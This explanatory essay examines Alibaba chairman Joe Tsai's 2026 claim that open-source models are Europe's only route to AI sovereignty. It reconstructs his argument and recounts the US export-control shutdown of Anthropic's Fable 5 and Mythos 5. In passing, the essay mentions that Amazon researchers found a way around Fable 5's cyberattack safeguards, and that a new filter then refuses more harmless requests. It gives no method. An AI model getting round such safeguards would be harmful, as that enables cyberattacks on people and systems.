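# Joe Tsai's claim that open source is the only way to AI sovereignty

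## What did Joe Tsai say in Turin?

On 7 October 2026 Joe Tsai, the chairman of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, told a conference in Turin that Europe should turn to open-source models if it wants to be independent in artificial intelligence (AI). *Joe Tsai* (Constantin, 2026), an article for the news site The Next Web, quotes him as saying, "I think the open source approach is the only way to go." By open source Tsai meant AI models that anyone can download and run on their own machines. His goal was AI sovereignty, which roughly means a country's ability to use and shape AI without a foreign state or company being able to stop it or see its data.

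Europeans were already arguing about how to achieve sovereignty. The Open Source Initiative's *Open letter* (2025) urged the French president, the German chancellor and the president of the European Commission to make open source central to their plans for digital sovereignty. In 2026 the European Union announced an Open Source Strategy, which according to *Europe and Open Source AI* (2026) promotes open-source technology in public administration and critical infrastructure. Tsai had also made his case at least twice earlier that year, at a summit in Dubai, covered in Business Today's *Claim sovereignty and claim ownership, says Alibaba chairman Joseph Tsai* (2026), and at a trade fair in Paris, covered in Caixin Global's *In AI Pitch, Alibaba Chairman Urges Europe to Look Beyond US Tech* (2026).

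### The session and the speaker

The conference, Wave by Vento, ran from 7 to 9 October and is the new version of Italian Tech Week, according to Sky TG24's *Italian Tech Week 2026 a Torino* (2026). It drew 10,000 people from 117 countries to the OGR, a converted railway works, according to QdS's *Wave* (2026). Tsai spoke on the first day to an audience of founders and investors, in a session called "The Other Side of the Story". His interviewer was James Anderson, the managing partner of Lingotto Innovation, an investment business that belongs to Exor, the holding company of Italy's Agnelli family. Because Tsai was answering questions on stage, no single word he used should be given too much weight.

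Tsai co-founded Alibaba in 1999 and is its chairman. He told Anderson that the company had grown very big and lost focus, and that in 2023 it narrowed to two businesses, e-commerce and what he calls "full-stack" AI. A full-stack AI company works on computing infrastructure, the models that run on it, and the applications people use.

Alibaba's models are called Qwen. Alibaba Cloud's *Joe Tsai on the Future of AI* describes Qwen as the company's flagship language model and one of the most widely used open-source models in the world. In slides prepared for EPFL, the Swiss technical university, Alibaba Cloud says that by its own count there are more than 325 open models from the company and more than 200,000 that other people have derived from them.

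Tsai was recommending to Europe the kind of product his company makes. Alibaba gives Qwen models away and earns money from the cloud services around them, a strategy it sets out in *Joe Tsai on the Future of Open-Source AI* (2026). He therefore has a commercial interest in the advice, though that doesn't settle whether it is good.

### What he advised

Tsai was talking about Europe. In the passage that Constantin quotes, he first calls open source "the opportunity for Europe", then says it is how Europe can become truly independent, and only then calls it "the only way to go". The headline on the page of Constantin's article mentions Europe, but in the shorter one that search engines and social networks display, open source is the only way to AI sovereignty in general. That broader claim is much less plausible, because the United States is home to the companies with the leading closed models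 and hardly needs downloadable models from abroad to protect itself against being cut off by those companies.

Tsai also said that Europe must invest seriously in computing infrastructure to run the models, and that it should both train and run them on machines in Europe. He argued that no country wants to depend entirely on another's technology, because a new government there could cut off the supply. The fullest account of these remarks is *阿里巴巴蔡崇信：开源是欧洲发展AI的最佳选择* (2026), in which the Chinese technology site IT之家 (IT Home) relays a Bloomberg report.

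Tsai's next piece of advice was that European companies could build an advantage on manufacturing records that nobody else has. He pointed out that Chinese factories hold records that are very valuable for training models, and that many European countries still have a large industrial base. *蔡崇信：中国公司在AI上坚定开源* (2026), a report by the Shanghai news outlet The Paper (澎湃新闻), also quotes him as saying that in Chinese factories, models trained on production data can help reduce the share of defective products and improve designs. A hypothetical European gearbox maker could download an open model, train it further on years of its own test results and fault reports, and run the trained model in a data centre that the company or a local supplier controls.

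Tsai also thinks Europe makes too little use of its AI researchers, whom Chinese and American laboratories compete to hire. He was optimistic about Europe's neoclouds, newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips. They are much smaller than the hyperscalers, the companies with the largest cloud networks, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Tsai estimated that the American hyperscalers together will invest around $1 trillion this year, and he conceded that China does not match that.

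Tsai's full position is narrower and more demanding than his famous sentence suggests. In his view, the models may come from abroad, but the machines, the industrial data and the people who work with them should be European. "The only way" means that Europe cannot reach sovereignty without open source. Tsai did not claim that open source would be enough by itself, and his advice on infrastructure would make little sense if he believed that.

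### Chinese openness and American papers

Part of the session was about why Chinese companies publish their models. By Constantin's account, Anderson wondered whether constraints such as the American restrictions on selling them chips had made Chinese companies more inventive. Tsai agreed and compared them to a child whose family is not wealthy, saying, "If you are scraping all along, that drives you." The Paper reports that he also compared AI companies to a top university that is open to the whole world and gives its students financial aid, and said they should share their advances so that more people benefit. He called this partly a philosophical choice by Chinese companies. In IT Home's account he also gave a more practical motive, that China favours open models and published research to spread its technology around the world. Both motives can be real, but they have different consequences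 for Europe, because a company that publishes its models to win users has less reason to continue once it has them.

Tsai contrasted this with American companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which mainly sell access to models they keep to themselves. According to IT Home, he said that the closed American laboratories no longer write papers because they do not want to share and would like to stay closed. This is an overstatement, since OpenAI and Anthropic both publish a fair amount of research, much of it on the safety of their models. They mostly withhold their best models and the data and training methods used to build them. Those matter most to a country that wants to build or run its own AI, so a weaker version of his contrast holds.

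### "The only way" or the best choice

The Chinese accounts word Tsai's main claim more softly. In IT Home's version of the Bloomberg report, open source is the best choice (最佳选择) for Europe if it wants to end its technological dependence on both China and the United States. The Paper reports that Tsai called open source Europe's opportunity, which matches the start of the passage in The Next Web, but it leaves out the part that contains the word "only".

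A single working alternative would refute the claim that open source is the only way to AI sovereignty, but not the claim that it is the best choice.

The evidence for "only" is better than the evidence for "best choice". Constantin quotes Tsai directly as saying "only". IT Home quotes him directly on infrastructure and closed laboratories, but "best choice" appears in its headline and in a sentence of reported speech, so it looks like a journalist's summary that has also been translated. Still, Tsai began his sentence with "I think", he was speaking live, and Constantin marks an omission in the middle of the quotation. It seems fair to hold Tsai to "only", though he may not have chosen the word carefully.

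### What "open" means here

Most of the dispute turns on a few technical terms.

A language model such as Qwen consists of a fairly short program and a huge list of numbers called weights. In training, the developers feed the program large amounts of text, check how badly it predicts each next piece, and adjust the weights so that it predicts slightly better. After trillions of predictions, the weights hold what the model has learned. Using the finished model is called inference: the program takes a question and uses the weights to calculate an answer piece by piece. Anyone who has the file of weights and powerful enough hardware can do this without anyone's permission. A model with 30 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 60 gigabytes. That fits on an ordinary laptop's disk, though running the model at a decent speed takes better hardware.

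Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on one's own data, as the gearbox maker in the example above would do. It costs a tiny fraction of what training from nothing costs because the model's weights already encode language and general knowledge. Compute means the chips, data centres and electric power needed to train and run models. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable in existence, takes a very large amount of compute in one place for weeks or months. Inference takes little compute for a single question, but the total adds up quickly when a whole country is asking questions.

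Models differ in how much of this their makers release. The maker of a closed model keeps the weights, and customers send questions over the internet and get answers back. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. *Towards European open digital ecosystems*, a paper from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, classes the frontier systems of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as closed. It says the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen dominate the open-weight field, where the French company Mistral also competes, though not at the frontier. According to Il Foglio's *Italy stands to benefit from open-source AI models* (2026), universities, hospitals, factories and public administrations can use available weights to adapt a model to their own field, run it in their own environment and use their own data. The same article warns that open weights don't exempt a model from the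 law, since general-purpose open models still face obligations under the EU's AI Act on copyright and on summaries of training data.

The maker of a fully open model publishes the weights, the training code, and either the training data or a full account of them, so that outsiders can study how the model was made and in principle rebuild it. Many open-source advocates would reserve the term "open source" for models of roughly this kind, including the Open Source Initiative, whose position appears in *Open Source and the future of European AI sovereignty*. Qwen models fall short of that standard because they come without their training data. Tsai and most journalists use "open source" to mean open-weight.

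### What "sovereignty" means here

The other half of Tsai's phrase is harder to pin down, because people who use it worry about different things.

Some worry mainly about losing access to AI. George Williamson, the head of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, thinks the country needs its own AI so that it doesn't depend on foreign systems that someone could cut off (Stan, 2026, *UK can’t rely on AI that could be switched off*). On this view, a country is sovereign if its AI keeps working whatever happens abroad.

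Others emphasize control. *To Save Europe’s AI Future, Choose Openness Over Protectionism*, an essay from the Washington think tank CEPA, argues that sovereignty depends on who controls the technology, not on where a company has its headquarters. The essay responds to supporters of a "EuroStack", who think European ownership matters and want Europe to build its own alternative at every level, from chips through cloud services to software.

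A paper from the Centre for Future Generations cautions that Europeans who adopt Chinese open-weight models uncritically would only swap one dependency for another. *Europe and Open Source AI* argues that the problem extends beyond markets to society as a whole. If a few companies in a few countries control AI, their infrastructure will influence the conditions under which European citizens access knowledge, services and opportunities.

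Suppose a hospital in Turin runs a Qwen model on servers in the city. Nobody in Beijing or Washington can switch off that copy by closing an account, and the patients' records need not leave the building. The hospital is in a strong position by CEPA's standard. Williamson could agree that the model will keep running but still object that Italy has no AI of its own. A EuroStack supporter would ask who made the chips in the servers, and the Centre for Future Generations would ask where the hospital expects to get its next model. Tsai uses "sovereignty" in a sense closest to CEPA's. He asks for European machines and data but is content for the model to come from elsewhere.

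## How does his argument run?

In Turin, Tsai stated his conclusion but gave only a few of his reasons. He had set out most of the reasons earlier in 2026, first in Dubai and then in Paris.

The Dubai session took place in early February at the World Governments Summit, where Tsai spoke alongside the American investor Chamath Palihapitiya. In the organiser's press release, World Governments Summit (2026), Tsai says governments have noticed open source because "they care about the sovereignty aspect and care about their data privacy." In *WGS 2026*, Dayanand's article for Gulf News, he explains that a government can put an open model on its own infrastructure, and that whatever it then does with the model "will have nothing to do with the original open source model maker". He concludes, "thereby you basically claim sovereignty and ownership of the model."

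Tsai's "thereby" is a bit quick, because sovereignty over one model is less than AI sovereignty, as the example of the Turin hospital shows. Palihapitiya favoured open source for a different reason, which Business Today reports as "total transparency" about what happens inside a model. Tsai's argument is stronger for not relying on this, because even the people who trained a model can only partly interpret its weights.

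Tsai said more on 18 June at VivaTech, a technology conference in Paris, where Christophe Jakubyszyn of the French business newspaper Les Echos interviewed him. They discussed sovereignty for only a few minutes. The South China Morning Post article *‘We’re all in’* (Ye, 2026) leads with Alibaba's investment plans, and Alibaba's written summary omits the sovereignty passage. The fullest record is Alibaba's video. Two websites, FindTube and CEO Interviews, have transcribed it by machine, but only FindTube kept his hesitations and false starts.

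Tsai said Europeans disagree about what sovereignty means, but he thought they mainly meant two things. The first is technology independence, which he took to mean that no supplier or foreign government has a kill switch that can end a customer's access. He said Europe had just seen a "live example", apparently the American government's decision that month to cut off access to Anthropic's frontier models, which Fortune (2026) describes as abrupt. The second is data privacy, the ability to use AI on confidential data without letting the data out.

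He said open source "solves both problems" because it is in effect free software that a company can download into its own data centre. A company that runs Qwen there has nothing more to do with Alibaba, which, he added, makes it hard for Alibaba to charge for the model. The company can also train the model further on its own data, inside its own private network.

### The argument in steps

Tsai never set his argument out formally. It can be reconstructed from the three talks like this:

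1. A country that wants AI sovereignty needs both technology independence and data privacy. (Mostly assumed.)
2. A foreign company or government can withdraw access to a closed model. (Argued.)
3. Nobody can withdraw a model that a country has downloaded and runs on its own machines. (Argued.)
4. The country can fine-tune the downloaded model behind its own firewall, so its data stay private. (Argued.)
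5. No other route gives a country both independence and privacy. (Assumed.)

Therefore, open source is the only way to AI sovereignty.

Tsai offered his definition of sovereignty as a summary of what he heard during a couple of weeks in Europe. The definition leaves out things other people want, such as a home-grown AI industry. Someone who insists on those can accept everything Tsai said about downloading and still reject his conclusion.

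Of Tsai's claims, the best supported is that access can be withdrawn. In Paris he had a recent example, and in Turin he added his general point about changes of government. The possibility matters even to a country that doesn't expect to be cut off, because someone else could still decide to do it.

The claim that nobody can withdraw a downloaded model holds only for copies that the user controls. In Paris, Tsai also described customers who use Qwen and buy computing from Alibaba, and he called the relationship between model and infrastructure "symbiotic". That same week, according to Alibaba's summary, the company announced a cloud region in France, its third in Europe after Germany and the United Kingdom. A French company that runs Qwen there has an open model and data stored in France, but Alibaba can still close its account. His argument therefore supports running the model yourself or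 with a supplier you trust, but not renting from Alibaba.

Tsai contrasted open models with American closed ones on privacy. He said that people who use the closed models through an API, which sends their questions to the maker's servers, have "no idea where your data is going", and that their most private questions end up as training material. The claim about training is exaggerated for businesses, because OpenAI and Anthropic promise not to train on their business customers' data by default. Still, a company that keeps its data behind its own firewall doesn't have to rely on such a promise.

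Tsai offered only fragments of support for the remaining premise, that no other route works. In Dubai, Business Today reports, he called building a full stack of infrastructure "a game for large economies". In Paris he said that four or five American companies would together invest more than $800 billion this year, and that Alibaba, with $25 billion a year in free cash flow from e-commerce, was not investing on the same scale. One could argue from this that if Alibaba can't match the Americans' spending, a European newcomer probably can't either, so Europe shouldn't count on training a frontier model of its own.

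Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of the Chinese AI company 01.AI, makes that argument openly in Capgemini's *Open vs. closed AI models*. Lee says the United States has enormous resources and China substantial ones, but most other countries have neither. He advises them to take a leading open model and continue training it for their own language, values and regulations. He calls this approach "the right one for almost all countries outside the US and China", a practical judgement that allows for exceptions. His argument also concerns frontier models, and a country might be content with a smaller model.

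Tsai himself mentioned another possible route to sovereignty in Paris. He described new companies that run a choice of models for their customers. They can offer closed models too, he said, if the maker gives them private access to the weights. A European hospital could then use an American closed model in a European data centre without its records ever reaching the maker. The hospital would have privacy without open source, but its independence is less clear, because the maker might end the agreement or its government might order it to. Tsai could reasonably say that the arrangement fails for that reason, but he didn't discuss it.

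Tsai's other premises can't fill this gap. If everything he said about downloading and fine-tuning is true, then open source is a way to get independence and privacy. To show that it is the only way, he would have to explain what is wrong with each alternative, and he did this only for closed models that customers reach over the internet.

### "You can't"

Jakubyszyn asked Tsai how Europe could trust China. The United States had just disappointed Europe, he said, and China could too. He worried that a Chinese company might one day cut off access, or have some hidden way to stop a model from working.

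Tsai replied that you can't rely on another government's word that it won't do something that harms you. But Europe, he said, currently has all its eggs in one basket. "Why not get a second basket?" he asked. He said Europe might develop its own basket in the long term, but it would at least have two for now.

Caixin independently reports the question and the words "you can't". It presents the whole pitch as advice to diversify suppliers so that Europe doesn't depend too much on American platforms. The baskets come from the two transcripts, which agree on them.

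Tsai's answer is frank and slightly surprising. He could have repeated that nobody can take back a downloaded model, so Europe needn't trust China at all. That would have addressed the worry about losing access to models Europe already has, but not the risk of hidden flaws in the weights or the possibility that Alibaba stops publishing new versions. Perhaps he had these problems in mind, or perhaps he just thought that a Chinese executive would have little success asking Europeans to trust the Chinese government.

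Whatever his reason, the reply rests on a different argument. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that Washington cuts Europe off in a given year, and the same chance that Beijing does. If the two decisions are independent, the chance that Europe loses both suppliers in the same year is one in a hundred. Having two suppliers therefore reduces Europe's risk even if it trusts neither, though by less if a single crisis could lead both governments to act, or if Europeans would need months to move their work from one supplier's models to the other's.

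This is a good argument for having several suppliers, which is a much weaker claim than that open source is the only way. The calculation doesn't depend on whether the suppliers publish their weights. A closed Chinese or French model would also provide a second supplier. An open model doesn't have to be Chinese, either. Tsai told the Paris audience that all the American companies keep their models closed, but Google and OpenAI have both released open-weight models. A second supplier also does nothing for privacy, because a company that sends its data to two closed suppliers has let two outsiders see it.

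The remark about Europe's own basket is also hard to reconcile with the word "only". If Europe may one day develop its own models, by Tsai's own account it has another way to become independent, though a slow one. Those models could be closed and still be safe from a foreign kill switch, provided the machines running them were also safe from one.

### From "one of the approaches" to "the only way"

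In Paris, Tsai denied the claim he would later make in Turin. In both transcripts, he calls open source "one of the approaches to achieve some degree of sovereignty." In FindTube's transcript, just before this, he also says that he doesn't consider open source a panacea and that "It's not the only approach." Those two sentences are missing from CEO Interviews, whose software tidied the text. FindTube's software misspells names (Qwen becomes "Quen"), but two sentences that fit so well with what follows are unlikely to be transcription errors. Even without them, "one of the approaches" implies that there are others.

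Less than four months later, Constantin quotes him as saying that open source is "the only way to go". Open source had gone from one approach among several to the only one, and the goal had gone from "some degree of sovereignty" to true independence. Neither Constantin nor the Chinese reports of the Turin session record a new argument for the stronger claim, such as a reason to think that European models or private agreements with closed laboratories won't work. He may have changed his mind over the summer, but it seems more likely that he was speaking loosely on stage.

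A later speech also suggests that Tsai uses "only" for emphasis. On 3 November, at the World Internet Conference in the Chinese town of Wuzhen, he used the word again, but for a different goal. *AI被闭源控制不能普及怎么办？* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site Guangming Online (光明网), quotes him as saying that only open source can make AI widespread (只有开源才能普及). He also said that on recent trips to Europe, people had asked him about the dominance of closed models. His answer was that open models let more people benefit from AI, and that running one in your own data centre can keep your data safe, though he didn't say this was the only way to do so.

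Still, a government that took the Turin sentence at its word would stop looking at the alternatives, so the claim deserves a proper test.

### Necessary and sufficient conditions

A condition is necessary for a goal if you can't reach the goal without it, and sufficient if meeting it guarantees that you reach the goal. Having petrol is necessary for driving a petrol car but not sufficient, because the car also needs wheels.

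In Dubai, Tsai said that a government that runs an open model on its own infrastructure "thereby" gains sovereignty over it. In Turin, he said that Europe can't become independent without open source. The first claim gives a sufficient condition and the second a necessary one, and neither claim follows from the other. Running an open model could be enough to gain sovereignty even if there were other ways to gain it.

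Even in Dubai, Tsai's argument required the government to supply the infrastructure, and his call in Turin for investment in computing infrastructure also assumes that a model isn't enough on its own. A ministry that downloaded the best open model in the world but had only office laptops to run it on would have very little sovereignty. Tsai thinks Europe needs both open models and local compute, so he could just as well have called building data centres the only way to AI sovereignty.

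Tsai claims that open models are necessary for sovereignty, and he accepts that they aren't sufficient, so Europe's shortage of data centres doesn't refute him. To refute "only", a critic needs a case where a country gets independence and privacy without open models. A critic could also argue that open source isn't a way to sovereignty at all because open models don't deliver independence, for instance if a foreign government could disable the chips they run on.

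The answer also depends on how much sovereignty is enough. Business Today quotes another speaker at the Dubai summit, who said that sovereignty is "not exclusive", meaning that a country can use many things from abroad as long as it fully controls some systems that nobody else can turn off. If the goal is only "some degree of sovereignty", as Tsai put it in Paris, there are many ways to achieve it, and adding a second closed supplier may be one. If the goal is complete independence, a Chinese model on imported chips probably falls short too. Tsai's claim that open source is the only way holds only if open models meet the chosen standard and nothing else does.

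A closed European model, run in Europe, is the hardest alternative for Tsai to rule out. It would be at least as independent as Qwen on the same machines, and European courts could enforce its maker's promises about data. The most natural way to exclude it is to add a requirement Tsai didn't state, that the model must also be very good and available soon, which makes the argument considerably stronger. Europe wants models close to the frontier within a year or two. It can't train them itself in that time, so they have to come from abroad. Foreign closed models are vulnerable to a kill switch, which leaves foreign open ones.

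This version fits what Tsai said in Paris about having two baskets "now" and perhaps a European one later. It makes open source the only way for now, and only for countries that want near-frontier models and can't make their own. It also depends on facts he didn't establish in any of these talks, including how good the open models are and how long Europe would need to build comparable ones.

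## Can a foreign government switch off a country's AI?

Tsai's "live example" of a kill switch had begun six days before he spoke in Paris on 18 June 2026, and it was still going on. The American government had ordered Anthropic to block foreigners from using its two newest models, and Anthropic had turned them off for everyone.

Anthropic had released the models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share one underlying model, which can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work.

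The US government's order to suspend access arrived on Friday 12 June at 5:21 pm Washington time. It covered every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both Fable and Mythos for all customers, including Americans. Kahn (2026) reported the shutdown in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* at 12:25 the next morning, so the shutdown took at most about seven hours.

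Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, kept working, so a company whose software relied on Fable 5 could switch to one of them. But Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's guide for businesses, advised customers to check first whether their contracts, internal policies and industry rules allowed the substitute.

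British MP Tom Tugendhat complained that dozens of British hospitals and companies had lost access overnight in the middle of vital research (SiliconANGLE, *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models*, 2026). The disruption was real, but Fable 5 had been out for only three days, so hardly anyone can have come to depend on it.

### The legal power

The Commerce Department used an export control, an order that limits which goods, software or technology may go to foreigners. Exporters usually check the department's published list of controlled items to see whether they need a licence. The department can also privately notify a single company that it now needs one, in an "is informed" letter that takes effect at once, without public consultation. It had used these letters before to block sales of advanced chips to China, as the law professor Alan Rozenshtein explains in *A Kill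 Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). In its letter to Anthropic, the department threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company didn't comply, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) examines the two legal grounds cited in the letter. One is a 2018 law that allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the Commerce Department had never used this power. The other is a regulation on items that might end up with the military intelligence services of certain countries, such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's lawyers say that using these grounds against every foreigner in the world is unprecedented.

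There is also some doubt about whether using a closed model involves an export at all, since the weights of Fable 5 never leave the company's servers. The department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought the department lacked that power. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* concludes that the order's legal backing was novel and uncertain. Rozenshtein, however, finds the legal framework plausible on its face, partly because some of a model's answers might count as controlled technology.

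These doubts did little to help Anthropic's customers. The company complied with the order within hours, but the lawsuit that Mayer Brown describes, filed by a customer with employees in Canada, came eleven days after the order. The government withdrew the order a week after the lawsuit.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told Congress in July that other agencies had not reviewed the letter and hadn't needed to, according to S&P Global (2026). A country that depends on a closed American model therefore can't count on a slow review to give it warning.

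### The stated reason and Anthropic's objection

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in the letter that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models. The immediate cause was a report by researchers at Amazon, an Anthropic investor, who had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said Anthropic had refused the government's request to fix the weakness or withdraw the model. A senior White House official called the export controls "a last resort", according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*.

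Anthropic replied that the weakness was narrow and had exposed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. It agreed that a government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent and fair legal process, but thought this process did not meet that standard. It later reported that, in its tests, several less capable models had found the same flaws, including Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

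Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but it had outside support from more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, who signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. But SiliconANGLE reports that on the day Fable 5 came out, a researcher at Britain's AI Security Institute announced "substantial progress" towards a much broader way around the safeguards. The government's worry about the safeguards therefore had some basis, even if the Amazon report was weak evidence for it.

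Some observers suspected a grudge. Earlier in the year Anthropic had refused to let the American military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had put the company on a national security blacklist.

Who was right matters little to a country worried about a kill switch. If the government was right, a security scare can end foreigners' access even when nobody in Washington means them harm, and if Anthropic was right, a mistake or a domestic quarrel can end it too. The foreign customers had no say in either case.

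### What the allies asked for

On Sunday 14 June the European Commission said it was assessing the practical consequences. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that such measures should not discriminate against partners, according to Reuters' *EU Commission looking at practical consequences of Anthropic decision, spokesperson says*. He also agreed that the new models raise serious cybersecurity concerns. The Commission thus objected to how the Americans had treated their partners without objecting to the idea that a government might restrict a dangerous model.

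Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of talks. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) says the EU lost that access within days. The EU may have lost only an offer, because Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* quotes a source at ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, as saying that the access was not yet confirmed.

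The British government spent the weekend lobbying the White House for an exemption, but a source close to President Trump said there was "zero chance" of one, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*, which relays a report in The Telegraph. The "zero chance" remark comes from a single anonymous source, but no British exemption followed.

The G7 leaders met in Évian, France, from 15 to 17 June. President Macron called it a "good thing" that American officials recognised the dangers of frontier models but criticised the order as "strictly nationalist", according to Newsday (2026). He said he had forcefully urged the United States not to keep the best AI to itself, and he promised more money for French AI in case cooperation failed. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, compared the shutdown to the 2008 financial crisis and warned against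 letting critical infrastructure depend on one provider. The leaders also discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to American models.

### How access came back

Access returned in stages, starting with American organisations. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter that let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported. The letter also exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and those of the approved organisations, but it left the ban on Fable 5 in place.

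On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. Fable 5 was back worldwide on 1 July, nineteen days after it disappeared. Foreign organisations that had been using Mythos 5 had to wait longer, because on 30 June Anthropic was still coordinating with the government on when to restore their access.

In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and address them, help develop standards for future models, and report malicious activity to the government, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic says it also trained a new filter that blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, but refuses more harmless requests. The company also says it promised to give the American government earlier access to important new models and computing power to test them.

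Anthropic made all these commitments to Washington. Neither account mentions any assurance to foreign customers that the same thing won't happen again. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, describes the possibility of the government turning the models off whenever it sees fit as a risk to the company's planned stock market listing.

### Earlier cut-offs

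Governments have interrupted digital services before, mostly through sanctions, which forbid companies to deal with particular people, firms or countries. The Harvard Law Review essay notes, for example, that American sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. Two cases from 2025 are closer to what Europeans worry about.

In February 2025 the Trump administration sanctioned Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague. In May the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email account. Microsoft acknowledged the disconnection but said it had never suspended its services to the court as a whole. Later that year the court decided to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package from Germany.

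In July 2025 Microsoft cut off Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, from its email and other services because of EU sanctions. Nayara went to court in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services within days. European sanctions, like American ones, can therefore lead an American company to cut off a customer in another country.

In all these cases, a company disconnected a customer because a government had the legal power to punish it for not doing so. Khan and Nayara were named targets of sanctions, but the June order applied to every foreigner, including citizens of close allies whom nobody had accused of anything. The research firm Gartner said this was the first time a government had blocked an AI model that customers were already using, and warned that it probably wouldn't be the last, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*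 (2026).

### How much did Europe lose?

A day after Tsai's talk in Paris, Afek Shamir of the research institute RAND Europe argued that Europe was not much worse off for the time being (*What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe*, AI Frontiers, 2026). He predicted that access would probably return, because the order also barred the foreign researchers whom American AI companies need to develop their models. He expected the economic damage to be modest, because other models could do most of the same work about as well. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was comparable and free of controls, and open models were only months behind. He added that European governments and critical infrastructure did not yet rely heavily on American AI models.

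Shamir was right that access would return, and Fable 5 was back twelve days after his article appeared. His reason for expecting this has held up less well. The letter of 26 June restored access to Mythos 5 for Anthropic's foreign employees while most foreign customers still had none. Washington can evidently exempt the researchers from a ban and keep it in place for others, so the next ban could last longer.

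In June the US government couldn't cut off foreigners without also cutting off Americans, which gave it a strong reason to settle quickly. Greenberg Traurig has since advised companies to work out which of their users are foreign nationals and to prepare for controls on other models. If AI companies learn to reliably tell foreign nationals from Americans, a future order could leave Americans' access alone, and the government would face less pressure at home to lift it.

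The argument about substitutes was also sound for most users in June, but one of the substitutes was less secure than it looked. On 26 June OpenAI released its next models, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of approved customers because the American government had asked it to. OpenAI called this a short-term step, but a European company that had switched from Anthropic to OpenAI to be safe would, for the same reason, have been unable to use its new supplier's best models. Two American suppliers are therefore not fully separate baskets, in the terms of Tsai's answer to Jakubyszyn.

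Shamir made an exception for cybersecurity, where defenders need to find flaws before attackers do and a slightly worse model may miss some. He also quotes a dissenting view from Aura Salla, a member of the European Parliament, who said that Europe was "better off without these models" because of the risks they pose. If Shamir is right about defence, later events are less reassuring than the quick return of Fable 5.

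On 1 September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving it to Britain's AI Security Institute for pre-release testing, although it gave the model to similar American organisations, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, which cites the Financial Times. The institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before that model's launch in June. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had no access to Mythos 5.1 either, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. These reports describe a decision by Anthropic and mention no government order, but the result is much the same for a foreign agency that wants the model.

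The American government still has the power it used in June. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". Shamir thought the order's lasting effect would be that every government had seen who holds the kill switch and how easy it is to press.

Shamir's estimate of how much damage this cut-off would do is compatible with Tsai's warning that a cut-off was possible. The June order shows that one is possible, at least for closed American models. But it covered two models from one company, which falls well short of switching off a whole country's AI. To do that, Washington would have to apply the same legal theory to every important American model. Mayer Brown's lawyers think the precedent could reach far beyond one or two developers. A ban that broad would be very expensive for American companies, and Macron warned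 at the G7 that they could lose value if they switched access on and off like a light.

Moving the servers to Europe would not have helped, because the June order was addressed to Anthropic and applied to users by nationality. Anthropic would have had to bar an Italian user from Fable 5 even if the model had been running in Turin. The letter also required a licence for transfers within a foreign country, which counts against the private access to closed weights that Tsai mentioned in Paris. Hosting data centres for American AI companies might still give Europe leverage, as Shamir suggests, because Washington would then have more to lose from a ban.

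Kimi K2.7 and Mistral's models, which Washington doesn't control, remained freely available throughout the ban. Tsai took the episode as a reason for Europe to download open models. The French politicians Jordan Bardella and Bruno Retailleau called it a wake-up call and urged Europeans to back home-grown companies such as Mistral. The June order supports both conclusions equally, because it is evidence against relying on closed American models but doesn't show which alternative is best.

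## What does a country control once it has downloaded a model?

Tsai's remedy for a cut-off is for a country to download an open model and run it domestically. The country needs the model's files, a licence to use them, software that can load them and machines with enough memory. To follow his advice on industrial data, it also has to train the model further. The model's maker loses most of its power over the user in this process, but keeps some at certain steps.

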